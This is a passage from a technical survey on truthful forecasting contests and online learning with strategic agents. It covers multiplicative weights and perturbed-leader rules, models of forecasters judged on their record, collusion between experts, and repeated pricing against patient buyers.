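Even with two honest contestants, no rule can avoid the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$. Suppose one always reports 1 and the other always reports 0, and the events either all have probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$ or all have probability $\frac12-\varepsilon$. Finding the better contestant then amounts to finding which way a coin is biased, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses.

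With 442 contestants, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires about 196,000 events, compared with about 1,800 for the highest-score rule with honest contestants. Much of that gap comes from the proof, since the same argument with the band of $\eta/2$ and $\eta=\varepsilon/6$ needs only $18\ln(2N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ events, or about 17,600. Frongillo and colleagues' bound for the exactly truthful lottery is about 2.3 million events.

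A contest with a few dozen events is still far too short. Suppose Kaggle had used the rule with $\eta=0.1$ for its 63 scored games, and one entrant had finished two points ahead of all 441 others. That entrant would have won with probability 0.28%, compared with 0.23% if Kaggle had picked a winner at random. For such a lead to matter much, Kaggle would have needed an $\eta$ of about 3, which makes the band so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

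### Which other rules have the property

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader. Each of them picks the weights that maximise

$$\eta\sum_i\pi_iQ_i-\mathcal R(\pi),$$

where the regulariser $\mathcal R$ is a penalty for concentrating weight on a few experts. With $\mathcal R(\pi)=\sum_i\pi_i\ln\pi_i$, the maximum is the exponential formula. Frongillo and colleagues prove their result for any regulariser under which the slope of an expert's weight, as a function of his score, changes by a limited proportion when the scores change a little. If $\beta$ is the limit on that proportional change, the band is $(\beta+1)\eta$.

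Another common choice, $\mathcal R(\pi)=\frac12\sum_i\pi_i^2$, fails this condition. With two experts, it gives expert 1 the weight $\frac12+\frac\eta2(Q_1-Q_2)$, cut off at 0 and 1. Between the cut-offs, a myopic expert is perfectly honest because his weight is linear in his score. But suppose he is behind by $1/\eta+0.05$ with one event left, and both experts believe its probability is 0.5. If he reports 0.5, his weight stays at zero. If he reports 1 and the event happens, he gains 0.25 on his rival and gets a weight of $0.1\eta$. So he reports 0 or 1, however small $\eta$ is. The exponential rule has no cut-offs, and even an expert who is far behind loses as much from a bad forecast, in proportion to his weight, as he gains from a good one.

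Follow the Perturbed Leader, the family that includes FPL-ELF, can have this property too. Frongillo and colleagues show that noise from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential, keeps reports within $\gamma$ of beliefs if its scale is $4/\gamma$. Their proof doesn't work for normally distributed noise. An expert who is far behind needs a lucky draw, and under the normal distribution each extra point of score helps him by a factor that grows with his deficit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 100, a point multiplies the relevant density by about 1.01 when he needs a draw of 100, and by about 1.65 when he needs 5,000. He therefore cares more about the outcome that brings him closer, which gives him a reason to gamble. With Laplace noise, the factor is the same at any deficit.

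### What the proof assumes

Everything above relies on the quadratic score. The proof needs a proper score that changes at a limited rate as the report changes, and Frongillo and colleagues expect it to extend to other such scores that are sufficiently curved. The logarithmic score, which Kaggle used, does not qualify because it has no lower limit, so a single round could change an expert's total by any amount. They are less sure that the proof extends to events with more than two possible outcomes.

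The expert also has to treat the events as independent. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) weakens this assumption. Each event may depend strongly on the others in its block of at most $B$ events, while the outcomes of all events outside the block together change its probability by less than $c$. In the paper's example, the events are local elections, races in the same state form a block, and $c$ measures the effect of national swings.

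Correlation widens the band in two ways. If an event happens, the expert now expects different results in the rest of its block, so the round can effectively move his total by up to $B$ points. And his probability for the event, given the outcomes outside the block, may differ from his report by up to $c$. A smaller learning rate, $\eta=\varepsilon/(80B)$, deals with the first problem, and a limit of $c=\varepsilon/20$ deals with the second. The rule then finds a winner within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

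$$\frac{400B^2\ln(8N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

events. With ten contestants, blocks of ten, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 30 million. The limit on $c$ is more restrictive still. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 0.005, so learning the result of every race outside a state may change a candidate's chances by at most half a percentage point. National polling errors are often large enough to break that limit.

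Some limit is unavoidable. Suppose that all the events share one probability, which is $\frac14$ or $\frac34$ with equal chance. The best forecast beforehand is $\frac12$ for every event, yet over many events either a contestant who always says $\frac14$ or one who always says $\frac34$ will beat it. More events don't help, because the winner still depends on which of the two probabilities is the true one.

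In both papers the expert's beliefs never change, and he takes his rivals' reports as given. Komiyama and colleagues let him treat those reports as evidence about the same round's outcome, and they object that the two papers' notion of incentives is weaker than theirs. For multiplicative weights, the band of $\eta/2$ is the same under either notion. Whatever his rivals report, their scores in the round are between 0 and 1, so the expert's log odds still differ by at most $2\eta$ between any two cases.

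Rivals who react to an expert's record are harder to analyze, because his report can then change their later reports. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that their result also holds for plans that depend on what rivals have done, but left such plans out because they are hard to combine with preferences that change over time.

### How much strategy is still worth

Because an expert's best report is rarely their exact belief, experts may still put effort into strategising. Frongillo and colleagues suggest a smaller $\eta$ to discourage this, and ask what value would stop it in practice.

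Replacing one truthful report with the best report raises an expert's weight in any given later round by less than $\eta^3/8$, which is about $1.4\times10^{-8}$ at $\eta=0.0048$. If he optimised all 10,000 reports, each affecting 5,000 later rounds on average, he would gain less than one extra selection over the whole game. An expert who cares only about the final selection would raise his chance of being chosen by at most 0.00014. Halving $\eta$ makes the gain per report eight times smaller but doubles the number of events that a contest needs.

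An expert who knew these figures would not bother to strategise. Real contestants may not know them, and no experiment seems to have tested whether people stop strategising when the reward is this small. An exactly truthful rule would make this question irrelevant, and Frongillo and colleagues ask whether one can match the order $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$. They suggest one possible route. If an expert's chance of winning were concave in all his reports together, the game would have an equilibrium in fixed reports, and the organiser could ask for beliefs and compute each expert's equilibrium reports for him. So far, they have proved concavity only in one report at a time.

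### Choosing several experts at once

Contests often reward more than one person. Kaggle's 2023 basketball contest, for example, paid the top eight entrants. Sadeghi and Fazel study a learner that chooses $m$ of the $N$ experts in every round. Its payoff is either the average score of the chosen experts, which is the simpler case, or 1 minus the product of their losses. With the product, one very good forecast is enough for a high payoff, and each further expert adds less.

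The learner could treat each possible group of $m$ experts as a single expert and run the Weighted-Score Update on the groups. With 100 experts and groups of five, it would have to keep about 75 million weights. Sadeghi and Fazel propose two more efficient algorithms.

The first one is for average scores. It is Follow the Perturbed Leader, except that it picks the $m$ experts with the lowest results instead of one. In their notation, $\eta$ is the scale of the noise, so a large $\eta$ means slow learning and small misreports, the reverse of its role in multiplicative weights. If the logarithm of the noise density changes at a rate of at most $K$ (for standard Laplace noise, $K=1$), every best report is within

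$$\frac{2K}{\eta-2K}$$

of the belief, and belief regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/m)}$. Their condition on the noise is sufficient but not necessary. It excludes the Gumbel distribution, although choosing the highest score after adding Gumbel noise is a well-known way to carry out multiplicative weights.

Their second algorithm fills the $m$ places one after another, using a separate copy of the Weighted-Score Update for each place. It works for both kinds of payoff. Each copy's update is linear in an expert's loss, so reporting honestly is exactly optimal for the expert. For average scores, the regret is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt m$.

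Sadeghi and Fazel define incentives by the next round only, but the two algorithms differ when experts also care about later rounds. They remark that the proof for the noisy algorithm also covers any weighted combination of later rounds, for the same reason as with multiplicative weights. The second algorithm has no such guarantee, because with $m=1$ it is the Weighted-Score Update, and the two-round example of Freeman and colleagues shows that an expert can gain by misreporting to it. A learner whose experts plan ahead should therefore prefer the noisy algorithm, even though it is only approximately truthful.

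They compared the two on forecasts of the 284 matches of the 2022–23 National Football League season, choosing five experts from groups of 20 and of 100. To imitate strategic behaviour under the noisy algorithm, they moved each forecast by a random amount within the theoretical limit, about 0.16 for groups of 20 and 0.26 for groups of 100 by their formula. The two algorithms had similar regret. The experiment tests whether the noisy algorithm tolerates random errors of that size, but a strategic expert would shift his reports in a direction that depends on his standing and his rivals. His shifts would also be smaller, at most about 0.035 and 0.051 by the odds calculation used for multiplicative weights.

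Sadeghi and Fazel also state that the noisy algorithm stays approximately truthful under bandit feedback, with regret of order $\sqrt{KNT\ln(N/m)}$. This claim needs a further argument, because their proof of approximate truthfulness relies on one round changing any expert's total by at most 1. Under bandit feedback, the estimated loss of an expert whom the learner chooses 1% of the time can reach 100, so a single report can change his total by 100.

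## A forecaster judged on a record: games in which beliefs and rivals change

In the algorithms so far, every round brings a new event, an expert reports on it once, and his rivals' later reports do not depend on his. Election forecasters, by contrast, forecast the same vote for months, learn more as it approaches, and read one another's forecasts.

Multiplicative weights protects the learner less in that setting. Suppose an organiser collects 50 weekly forecasts of one election and scores them all on election night. The result can change an expert's total by up to 50 points instead of 1, so the band containing his best report becomes 50 times as wide. With $\eta=0.0048$, the earlier calculation guarantees only that he reports within 0.12 of his belief, instead of within 0.0024.

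### Hiring a forecaster who is still learning

In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) consider a politician who may run for president in the next election and wants to hire a good forecaster. They ask how she should judge one she watches at work during the current campaign.

1. The electorate favours one of two candidates, each with probability ½. The forecaster is good or bad, also with probability ½ each, and only he knows which.
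2. In each of $T$ periods, he privately receives a signal that points to one candidate. It is right with probability $\alpha_g$ if he is good and $\alpha_b$ if he is bad, where $\tfrac12<\alpha_b<\alpha_g<1$. He then reports a signal, which need not be the one he received.
3. The election takes place. The favoured candidate usually wins, but a late event such as bad weather on polling day can change the result.
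4. The politician hires the forecaster or turns him down, following a rule that she announced at the start.

The employer gets 1 if she hires a good forecaster, $-1$ if she hires a bad one and 0 if she hires nobody. The forecaster gets 1 if she hires him, whatever his ability. If he is equally likely to be good or bad, her expected payoff is half the difference between a good forecaster's chance of getting the job and a bad one's.

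Suppose there are two periods and the favoured candidate always wins. A good forecaster's signals are right 90% of the time and a bad one's 60%. If the politician could see the signals herself, she would hire the forecaster only when both signals were right. That happens with probability 0.81 for a good forecaster and 0.36 for a bad one, so her payoff would be 0.225.

She sees only his reports, however, and the rule gives him a reason to misreport. If his first signal favours candidate A and his second favours B, he can't get the job by reporting honestly, but he gets it half the time by reporting A twice. So both types always report the same candidate twice. A good forecaster now gets the job with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.6, so her payoff falls to 0.15.

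A forecaster judged on his record is tempted to keep his reports steady, because steadiness is a sign of ability. A good forecaster's two signals conflict 18% of the time and a bad one's 48%, so a forecaster who changes his mind is probably bad. With many periods and a noisy outcome, a politician who could see the signals might hire someone whose signals nearly all pointed to the loser, because those signals agreed so closely. But any forecaster can submit a steady record. Confidence is just as easy to fake. After one signal, a good forecaster is 90% sure and a bad one 60% sure, and both will report 90% if the politician rewards bold percentages.

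### One prediction, on a well-chosen date

Deb and colleagues prove that, among rules that don't use chance, the politician can do no better than to pick one date, ask the forecaster on that date who will win, and hire him if he is right. She ignores what he says on other dates. He has no reason to lie, since naming the candidate he thinks more likely to win gives him the best chance of getting the job.

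The proof relies on the decision being yes or no. After the forecaster's earlier reports, each possible last report leads to one of four responses: hire him whatever happens, never hire him, hire him if A wins, or hire him if B wins. If some record got him the job whatever happened, every forecaster would submit it, and she would learn nothing. He avoids records that never get him the job. His only remaining choice is between A and B, so he is just predicting the winner. Letting him choose his own date doesn't help either, because he loses nothing by waiting and may learn more.

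The timing of her question matters when there are more than two periods. In the two-period example, it makes no difference whether she asks after the first signal or the second. The second signal either agrees with the first or leaves him at 50–50, so it never improves his chance of being right.

| Signals before the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
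| 1 or 2 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.972 | 0.648 | 0.324 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.991 | 0.683 | 0.309 |
| 21 or 22 | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.174 |

The gap between the two forecasters' chances of being right grows while the good one learns faster and shrinks as the bad one catches up. Deb and colleagues compare this to an exam with one difficult true-or-false question, where everyone guesses if there is too little time and everyone gets it right if there is too much. If the good forecaster's signals were right 95% of the time, the politician should ask after the first signal, because the gap is 0.35 then and slightly smaller after three. A noisy election result shrinks every gap in the same proportion, so the best date doesn't change.

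The rule reveals very little about the forecaster's belief, because it treats 55% and 95% alike. The politician could learn the exact number by hiring him with probability 1 minus his quadratic loss. After one signal, a good forecaster would then get the job with probability 0.91 and a bad one with probability 0.76. That gap of 0.15 is half the gap under the plain prediction, so the rule that elicits the most honest detail separates good forecasters from bad ones less well.

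### Chance, promises and money

If the politician can randomize her hiring, she can discourage waiting. In the three-period example, she hires the forecaster for certain if he predicts correctly after two signals, but only with probability $\tfrac56$ if he waits for the third and then predicts correctly. A forecaster whose first two signals agree predicts at once, because a third can't change his mind. If the first two signals conflict, a bad forecaster is indifferent, since he is hired with probability 0.5 if he predicts at once and $0.6\times\tfrac56=0.5$ if he waits, while a good one strictly prefers to wait. The good forecaster gets the job with probability 0.945 and the bad one with probability 0.6, a gap of 0.345, compared with 0.324 for a single prediction after three signals.

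Deb and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rule for three periods whenever a bad forecaster is more likely than a good one to get exactly two signals right, as in this example. They also show that adding chance to the rule always helps if the record continues long enough after the best date for a single prediction. They do not give a general description of the best random rule. With longer records, a bad forecaster may gain from misreporting in many different situations, and the problem becomes intractable.

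The politician can do as well without committing to the single-prediction rule. In one equilibrium without commitment, the forecaster reports at random on every date except the chosen one. She loses nothing by ignoring the random reports, and because she ignores them, he loses nothing by making them. But in another equilibrium he reports at random on every date and she learns nothing, so she isn't guaranteed to do as well without commitment.

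The result still holds if forecasters differ in any number of ways, if signals change in kind over time, or if the forecaster doesn't know at first how good he is, but it requires an event with only two outcomes. One of the paper's examples has three equally likely outcomes and three signals. A good forecaster's signals each name an outcome that won't happen, while a bad one's name the right outcome half the time. If the politician asks for one prediction at the end, the good forecaster is right with probability $\tfrac78$ and the bad one with probability $\tfrac{9}{16}$. She does better by making the forecaster rule out one outcome after the first signal and choose between the other two at the end. The good forecaster does as well as before because he rules out an outcome he knows to be wrong, but the bad one sometimes rules out the right outcome, so his chance falls to $\tfrac{17}{32}$.

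In the two-outcome example, she could solve her problem completely by hiring only a forecaster who accepts a side bet on his first signal, which pays him \$400 if the signal is right and costs him \$3,600 if it is wrong. A good forecaster breaks even on average. A bad one expects to lose \$1,200, so he declines if the job is worth less than that to him. This assumes that forecasters can cover the loss and don't mind the risk.

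As evidence that forecasters are honest when they have nothing to gain by lying, Deb and colleagues cite reports that forecasters often give the same numbers in anonymous surveys that they prepared for publication. This evidence is weak, because the numbers would also match if a forecaster distorted his published forecasts and copied them into the survey.

### Bold at first, stubborn later

Clients and journalists judge most forecasters on their whole record, without announcing a rule. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager in a similar position, who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information. Later he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information calls for it.

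A forecasting example shows why both mistakes can come from the same motive. Suppose everyone starts with the same estimate of some quantity, and the error of that estimate has variance 1. Each period, the forecaster gets a reading with independent, normally distributed noise, of variance $v=0.5$ if he is good and $v=4$ if he is bad. If he is honest, the typical size of his revision in period $t$ is

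$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{(v+t-1)(v+t)}}.$$

In the first period that is 0.82 for a good forecaster and 0.45 for a bad one. In the second it is 0.37 for both, and by the fifth it is 0.14 for the good one and 0.24 for the bad one. An audience that knows this will see a large first move as a sign of skill and a large late revision as a sign that the early forecasts were poor. So a forecaster who wants to impress the audience overstates his first reading and then resists changing his mind.

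Prendergast and Stole say that their results come purely from what the audience learns about the manager's competence, not from any curvature in his rewards. The distortion can therefore arise without a prize that rewards gambling, such as the prize in a winner-take-all contest. Later work finds related effects. In *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, Halac and Kremer consider a manager who may put off quitting a failing project because admitting failure would hurt his reputation. Shahanaghi (2024), in *Investment Timing and Reputation*, finds that an agent who can invest only once, and irreversibly, may invest too early or too late out of concern for his reputation.

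The weight updates in the earlier sections score each forecast against the outcome, regardless of how it differs from the previous forecast, so they don't reward a bold start or a steady record for its own sake. A learner who reads the record and adjusts the weights by hand might reward either one.

### Rivals who react

A rival's reports are fixed if they form a list of numbers, one for each remaining round. Under a contingent plan, his reports depend on what has happened, including what the other experts reported, so an expert's report today can change what his rivals report tomorrow.

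Two experts can both gain from this, as the following example shows. Carol and Dan start with equal weights under multiplicative weights with $\eta=0.1$, and each is certain that the events of both rounds will happen. Carol cares only about being selected in round 2, and Dan cares only about the final selection after round 2. If both report honestly, their weights stay at 0.5. Instead, they agree on the following.

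1. In round 1, Carol reports 1 and Dan reports 0.5. He loses 0.25, and her weight in round 2 rises to 0.506.
2. In round 2, Dan reports 1. Carol reports 0 if Dan kept his side of the bargain, and 1 otherwise. She loses 1, and his final weight is 0.519.

Both experts do better than they would by being honest, and the learner does worse. Its expected loss is 0.125 in round 1 and 0.506 in round 2, although both experts knew both answers. Carol's plan has to be conditional, because if she were going to report 0 in any case, Dan would report 1 in round 1 and finish at 0.525.

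Carol is willing to help Dan because she no longer cares about any selection once round 2 has begun. Frongillo and colleagues exclude such experts by assuming that everyone always values at least one later selection. Suppose she values the final selection a tenth as much as the one in round 2. She still prefers the deal to honesty in both rounds, but once Dan has done his part, she would rather break it by reporting 1. Dan would foresee this, so the deal would need a contract or a continuing relationship. For example, if they meet in repeated contests, each starting from equal weights and none known to be the last, Dan can threaten never to cooperate again if she breaks her promise. Carol then keeps it if her discount factor from one contest to the next is above about 0.36.

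None of the guarantees for forward-looking experts covers Dan. Those for the lottery algorithms assume that he regards different rounds as independent, but Carol's second report depends on his first. The result for multiplicative weights assumes that her reports are fixed. Only the Weighted-Score Update's guarantee for myopic experts holds against any plan a rival might follow, because a myopic expert's next weight depends on the current round's reports, and his rivals choose theirs before they see his.

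Experts can also collude without any contingent plan. Suppose two of three experts believe 0.7 and 0.3. If they report honestly, their quadratic losses add up to 0.58 whether or not the event happens, but if both report 0.5, the losses add up to 0.50. In the basic event lottery, this lowers the third expert's chance of winning each point by about 1.3 percentage points. Each of the two thinks he would have beaten the other by being honest, so they need to agree to share the proceeds, but then both gain for certain. A guarantee that no expert gains by misreporting alone doesn't rule out this collusion.

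### How far honesty survives contingent plans

Carol and Dan's example conflicts with a literal reading of Frongillo and colleagues' conjecture that multiplicative weights stays approximately truthful under contingent plans. Dan's report of 0.5 is 0.5 away from his belief, but it is not strictly dominated because it is his best reply to Carol's plan. To hold, the conjecture would have to limit which plans count, for instance to those a rival would still want to carry out when the time came.

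With that limit, exactly truthful algorithms do well if everyone knows which round is the last. Under FPL-ELF, all the experts are honest in the last round, so their reports in that round don't depend on the past. In the round before, each expert in effect faces fixed reports and is honest too, and so on back to the first round. Dan couldn't rely on Carol's promise, so he would report honestly. The argument starts from the last round, so it doesn't apply when that round is unknown.

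Under multiplicative weights, the same reasoning quickly becomes weaker in earlier rounds. With two experts and $\eta=0.0048$, each reports within 0.0024 of his belief in the last round, so a rival can vary her last report by up to 0.0048 depending on the past, and her loss by up to 0.0096. One round earlier, a misreport of size $x$ raises an expert's expected loss by $x^2$, so a change of 0.0096 in the rival's loss could justify a misreport of about 0.1. In the round before that, rivals can reward each other more, and the limit rises to about 0.63. One more round back, the argument rules out nothing. This is a worst case, since it assumes that rivals reward a misreport as much as they can, and a proof of the conjecture would have to show that they would not.

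A learner can also keep reports and weights secret until the last round, which makes it harder for experts to carry out plans that depend on earlier reports or weights. Secrecy would not stop two experts who had already agreed to report the same number, and pollsters and election forecasters publish their numbers anyway.

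## Patient buyers and patient agents: how discounting limits what a learner can learn

A seller who wants to know what a buyer would pay sees only whether he buys, so she can't check her estimate the way a learner can check a forecast against the outcome. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied this problem in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, with online advertising in mind. Websites sell advertising space one page view at a time in automated auctions, and many of these auctions attract a single bidder. The seller then in effect sets a price, which the advertiser accepts or refuses, and the same advertiser may come back for thousands of page views a day.

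In the simplest version, the buyer values every item at the same amount $v$ between 0 and 1, and only he knows $v$. In each of $T$ rounds, the seller offers him an item at a price $p$. If he accepts, she earns $p$ and he gains $v-p$. If he refuses, neither gets anything. Before the first round, she announces the algorithm that will set her prices, and he then chooses the responses that are best for him over the whole game.

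### Strategic regret

The seller could treat each possible price as an expert and run a no-regret algorithm under bandit feedback. Suppose the buyer's value is 1 and he refuses every price above 0.05. Higher prices earn nothing, so the algorithm settles near 0.05. Its regret is low because no fixed price would have earned more against the responses he gave, but an honest buyer would have paid almost 1 in every round. Faster learning hurts the seller, because the buyer gets his low price sooner.

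Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's revenue against what she would have earned from a truthful buyer, who accepts any price up to his value. With a fixed value, the strategic regret is

$$vT-\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,p_t,$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if the buyer accepts the price $p_t$ and 0 if he refuses, and he responds in the way that is best for him. Like belief regret, it compares the learner with what it could have achieved if it had known the other side's private information.

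The seller can keep strategic regret low only if the buyer is less patient than she is. This is often true in advertising. For example, an advertiser promoting a film has little use for page views long after its release. Amin and colleagues multiply the buyer's gain in round $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and leave the seller's revenue undiscounted. The sum of these multipliers, $T_\gamma$, is close to the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ in a long game. Without discounting, it equals the number of rounds, $T$.

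### A buyer who values the good at 1

Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1 and multiplies the price by

$$\beta=\frac{\sqrt T}{1+\sqrt T}$$

after each refusal. It never raises the price. With 10,000 rounds, $\beta$ is about 0.99, so each refusal lowers the price by about 1%.

Amin and colleagues prove that once it pays the buyer to accept, he keeps accepting. He only has to choose how many times to refuse first. If his value is 1 and he refuses $k$ times, his discounted gain in a long game is $\gamma^k(1-\beta^k)/(1-\gamma)$. One more refusal raises this as long as the current price, $\beta^k$, is above

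$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\beta}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1+T_\gamma/\sqrt T}.$$

The table shows what he does in a game of 10,000 rounds, where a truthful buyer would pay the seller 10,000 in total.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Refusals | Price he then pays | Strategic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.914 | 865 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.503 | 5,002 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 10,000 | 459 | 0.010 | 9,901 |

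When the effective horizon is much shorter than $\sqrt T$, the buyer pays about $T_\gamma/\sqrt T$ less than his value in each round. Over $T$ rounds, the seller loses about $T_\gamma\sqrt T$, the same order as the bound Amin and colleagues prove. She doesn't need to know $\gamma$ to run the algorithm. If she cut the price by less than 1% after each refusal, the buyer would gain less from refusing, but she would take longer to reach buyers with low values. Even at 1%, a truthful buyer with value 0.2 has to refuse 162 times before he can buy.

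*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proves that no algorithm in a broad family of pricing algorithms has strategic regret below order $\sqrt T$. It also gives a different algorithm, designed to deter the buyer from refusing prices below his value, that comes within a factor of order $\log T$ of the lower bound.

If the buyer's value changes randomly from round to round, the seller learns little from one refusal about what he would usually pay. For this case, Amin and colleagues divide the game into phases that double in length. In each phase, the seller first tries every price on a fixed list many times, then spends the rest of the phase charging the one that earned the most. The long trial improves her estimates and discourages lying, because a buyer who wants to mislead her has to forgo many good purchases. If the effective horizon is $T^c$, the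 regret is of order $T^{\sqrt c}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds and an effective horizon of 10, for example, $c=\frac14$ and the order is $\sqrt T$.

### Why a patient buyer can't be exploited

Amin and colleagues prove that for any seller algorithm, there is a buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer does not discount, this bound is $T/12$, so no algorithm can guarantee the seller sublinear regret.

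To see why, suppose the seller faces one of two buyers, neither of whom discounts, and doesn't know which. One values the good at ½ and the other at 1. Let $A$ be the number of items that the low-value buyer would buy, on average, under the seller's algorithm.

1. The low-value buyer never pays more in total than his purchases are worth to him, so the seller earns at most $A/2$ from him. A truthful buyer would have paid $T/2$, so her regret is at least $(T-A)/2$.
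2. The high-value buyer can copy every response of the low-value one. He then sees the same prices and buys the same items, each of which is worth ½ more to him, so he gains at least $A/2$. His best strategy gives him at least as much, and the seller's regret is therefore at least $A/2$.

These two regrets add up to at least $T/2$, so one of them is at least $T/4$. If the buyers discount, the same steps with each round weighted by $\gamma^{t-1}$ give a lower bound of $T_\gamma/4$. This case also uses the fact that a buyer's best strategy gains him at least as much without discounting as with it, which Amin and colleagues prove from his freedom to stop buying at any time.

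The seller can still learn the buyer's value. If she draws every price at random, his responses don't affect later prices, so he answers honestly and she soon has a good estimate. But she can't profit from the estimate, because once her prices depend on his answers, he has a reason to answer dishonestly.

The seller's advantage therefore comes from being more patient than the buyer. Economists have long known, as Zuo (2026) explains in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, that when the two discount at the same rate, the seller can do no better than post the same price in every round, based on her initial beliefs. When the buyer is less patient, she could even profit without selling anything, by lending him money. A buyer with $\gamma=0.99$ would accept \$1 in round 1 in return for paying \$2.70 in round 100. Zuo rules out such loans by letting the buyer leave at any time.

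### Waiting before using an answer

A seller who knows roughly how patient a buyer is can make the buyer's refusals less useful to him by reacting to them late. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to an action and the other responds after seeing it, as a buyer responds to a price. Here the learner commits and the agent responds.

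Suppose the learner's action in each round depends only on responses that are at least $D$ rounds old. Then today's response can't affect anything for the next $D$ rounds. If the agent's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, everything from then on is worth at most

$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\gamma^{D+2}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

to him today. He will therefore never give up more than this now to influence the learner. To keep it below a tolerated gain $\varepsilon$, a delay of

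$$D=T_\gamma\ln\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the effective horizon is 100 rounds and the delay is $100\ln 10{,}000$, or about 921 rounds. With $\gamma=0.9$, it is about 69 rounds. The tolerance itself matters much less, since lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the first delay only to about 1,151 rounds.

A delayed agent is almost myopic, but a buyer may still refuse a price that is within $\varepsilon$ of his value, so the learner's algorithm has to tolerate small errors. Haghtalab and colleagues do this for pricing with a cautious binary search. The seller keeps an interval that contains the buyer's value and posts its midpoint as a test price. After his answer, she discards a quarter of the interval instead of half, in case he lied about a price close to his value. She then posts a safe price, which he is sure to accept, until the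 delay has passed, and only then lets his answer affect her prices.

For the buyer with value 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a direct calculation gives a strategic regret of about 3,300 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 5,002 for the falling price. Over a million rounds, the figures are about 3,500 and 91,000. Much of the loss from waiting comes early, because the first two safe prices are zero and the seller gives the good away for more than 1,200 rounds.

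If the seller knows $\gamma$, the regret is in general of order $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$. If she doesn't, she can run several copies of the search with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine the intervals from the copies that are slow enough to be reliable. The regret is then of order $\log T\,(T_\gamma+\log T)$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Offering a choice instead of a price

When a buyer refuses a posted price, the seller loses the whole sale. Zuo avoids this by having the seller offer two options in each round. If she knows that the buyer's value lies between $a$ and $a+\delta$, she offers the following.

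- The full item costs $a+\delta^2/2$.
- A share $1-\delta$ of the item costs $(1-\delta)a$. The share can be a probability of getting the item or a lower level of service.

The full item is worth $\delta v$ more to the buyer than the other option and costs him $\delta a+\delta^2/2$ more. A myopic buyer therefore takes it exactly when $v$ is above the midpoint, $a+\delta/2$. Whichever option he chooses, the seller loses at most about $2\delta$ in that round.

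A patient buyer might choose the wrong option to get better terms later, so the seller repeats the same menu until the remaining rounds are worth very little to him compared with those he has just played. Regret per round is high in early phases, but it shrinks with the interval while the phases lengthen only slowly, so total regret is of order $T_\gamma$. Zuo proves that no menu can do better because, as in the two-buyer argument, the seller has to either sell less to low-value buyers or leave more surplus to high-value ones.

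For a fixed $\gamma$, the regret from menus therefore stays bounded however long the game lasts. Posted prices can't achieve this, because their regret grows as $\log\log T$ even against a myopic buyer. The result covers a single buyer with a fixed value.

### A classifier that people try to fool

Haghtalab and colleagues also apply delay to strategic classification, in which people change their data to get a better decision. In each round, the learner publishes a linear scoring rule based on $d$ features. An agent whose true label is negative can, at a cost, alter his features to raise his score, as a spammer might reword a message. Agents with positive labels do not alter their features. The learner then sees the resulting features and the true label.

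Against myopic agents, an earlier algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$. With patient agents, Haghtalab and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}+d^2,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The method is to run $D$ copies of the myopic algorithm in rotation, so that each copy acts only in every $D$th round and has to wait that long before using an answer. Each copy plays $T/D$ rounds, and the regrets of the $D$ copies add up to

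$$D\,\sqrt d\,(T/D)^{3/4}=D^{1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}.$$

$D$ is proportional to the effective horizon, apart from logarithms, so a tenfold increase in the horizon raises the bound by a factor of about 1.8. The learner then needs ten times as many rounds to keep the same average regret.

The delay has to be long in practice because the proof sets the tolerated gain extremely low. It does so because small lies can distort the algorithm's estimates of which way to adjust its rule. With ten features, 10,000 rounds, $\gamma=0.99$ and the other constants set to 1, the formula gives about 3,063 copies. Each would act only three or four times, too few to learn anything. The guarantee becomes useful only in much longer games.

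The argument about delay works for a population of agents as well as for a single agent, as long as each agent discounts the future at the assumed rate.

### Many buyers and changing goods

Real sellers price goods that differ from one another, using features such as the website, the time of day or the type of user. *Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2014) gave the first algorithm for this setting whose regret against a strategic buyer is sublinear, of order $T^{2/3}$. Most later work assumes that the features and values come from a fixed distribution.

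Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, drop that assumption and allow several buyers who return at different times. They give the example of a bakery that buys milk every day and bids too little for a few days to get the producer to lower the price. In their model, each buyer submits a sealed bid, and the seller sells if her price is no higher than the bid. Because the buyers' best strategies depend on one another, the game may have several equilibria, and Huh and Kandasamy measure regret in the one that is worst for the seller. They point out that earlier guarantees with several buyers may hold only in some equilibria.

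Their mechanism limits a bid's influence by chance instead of by delay.

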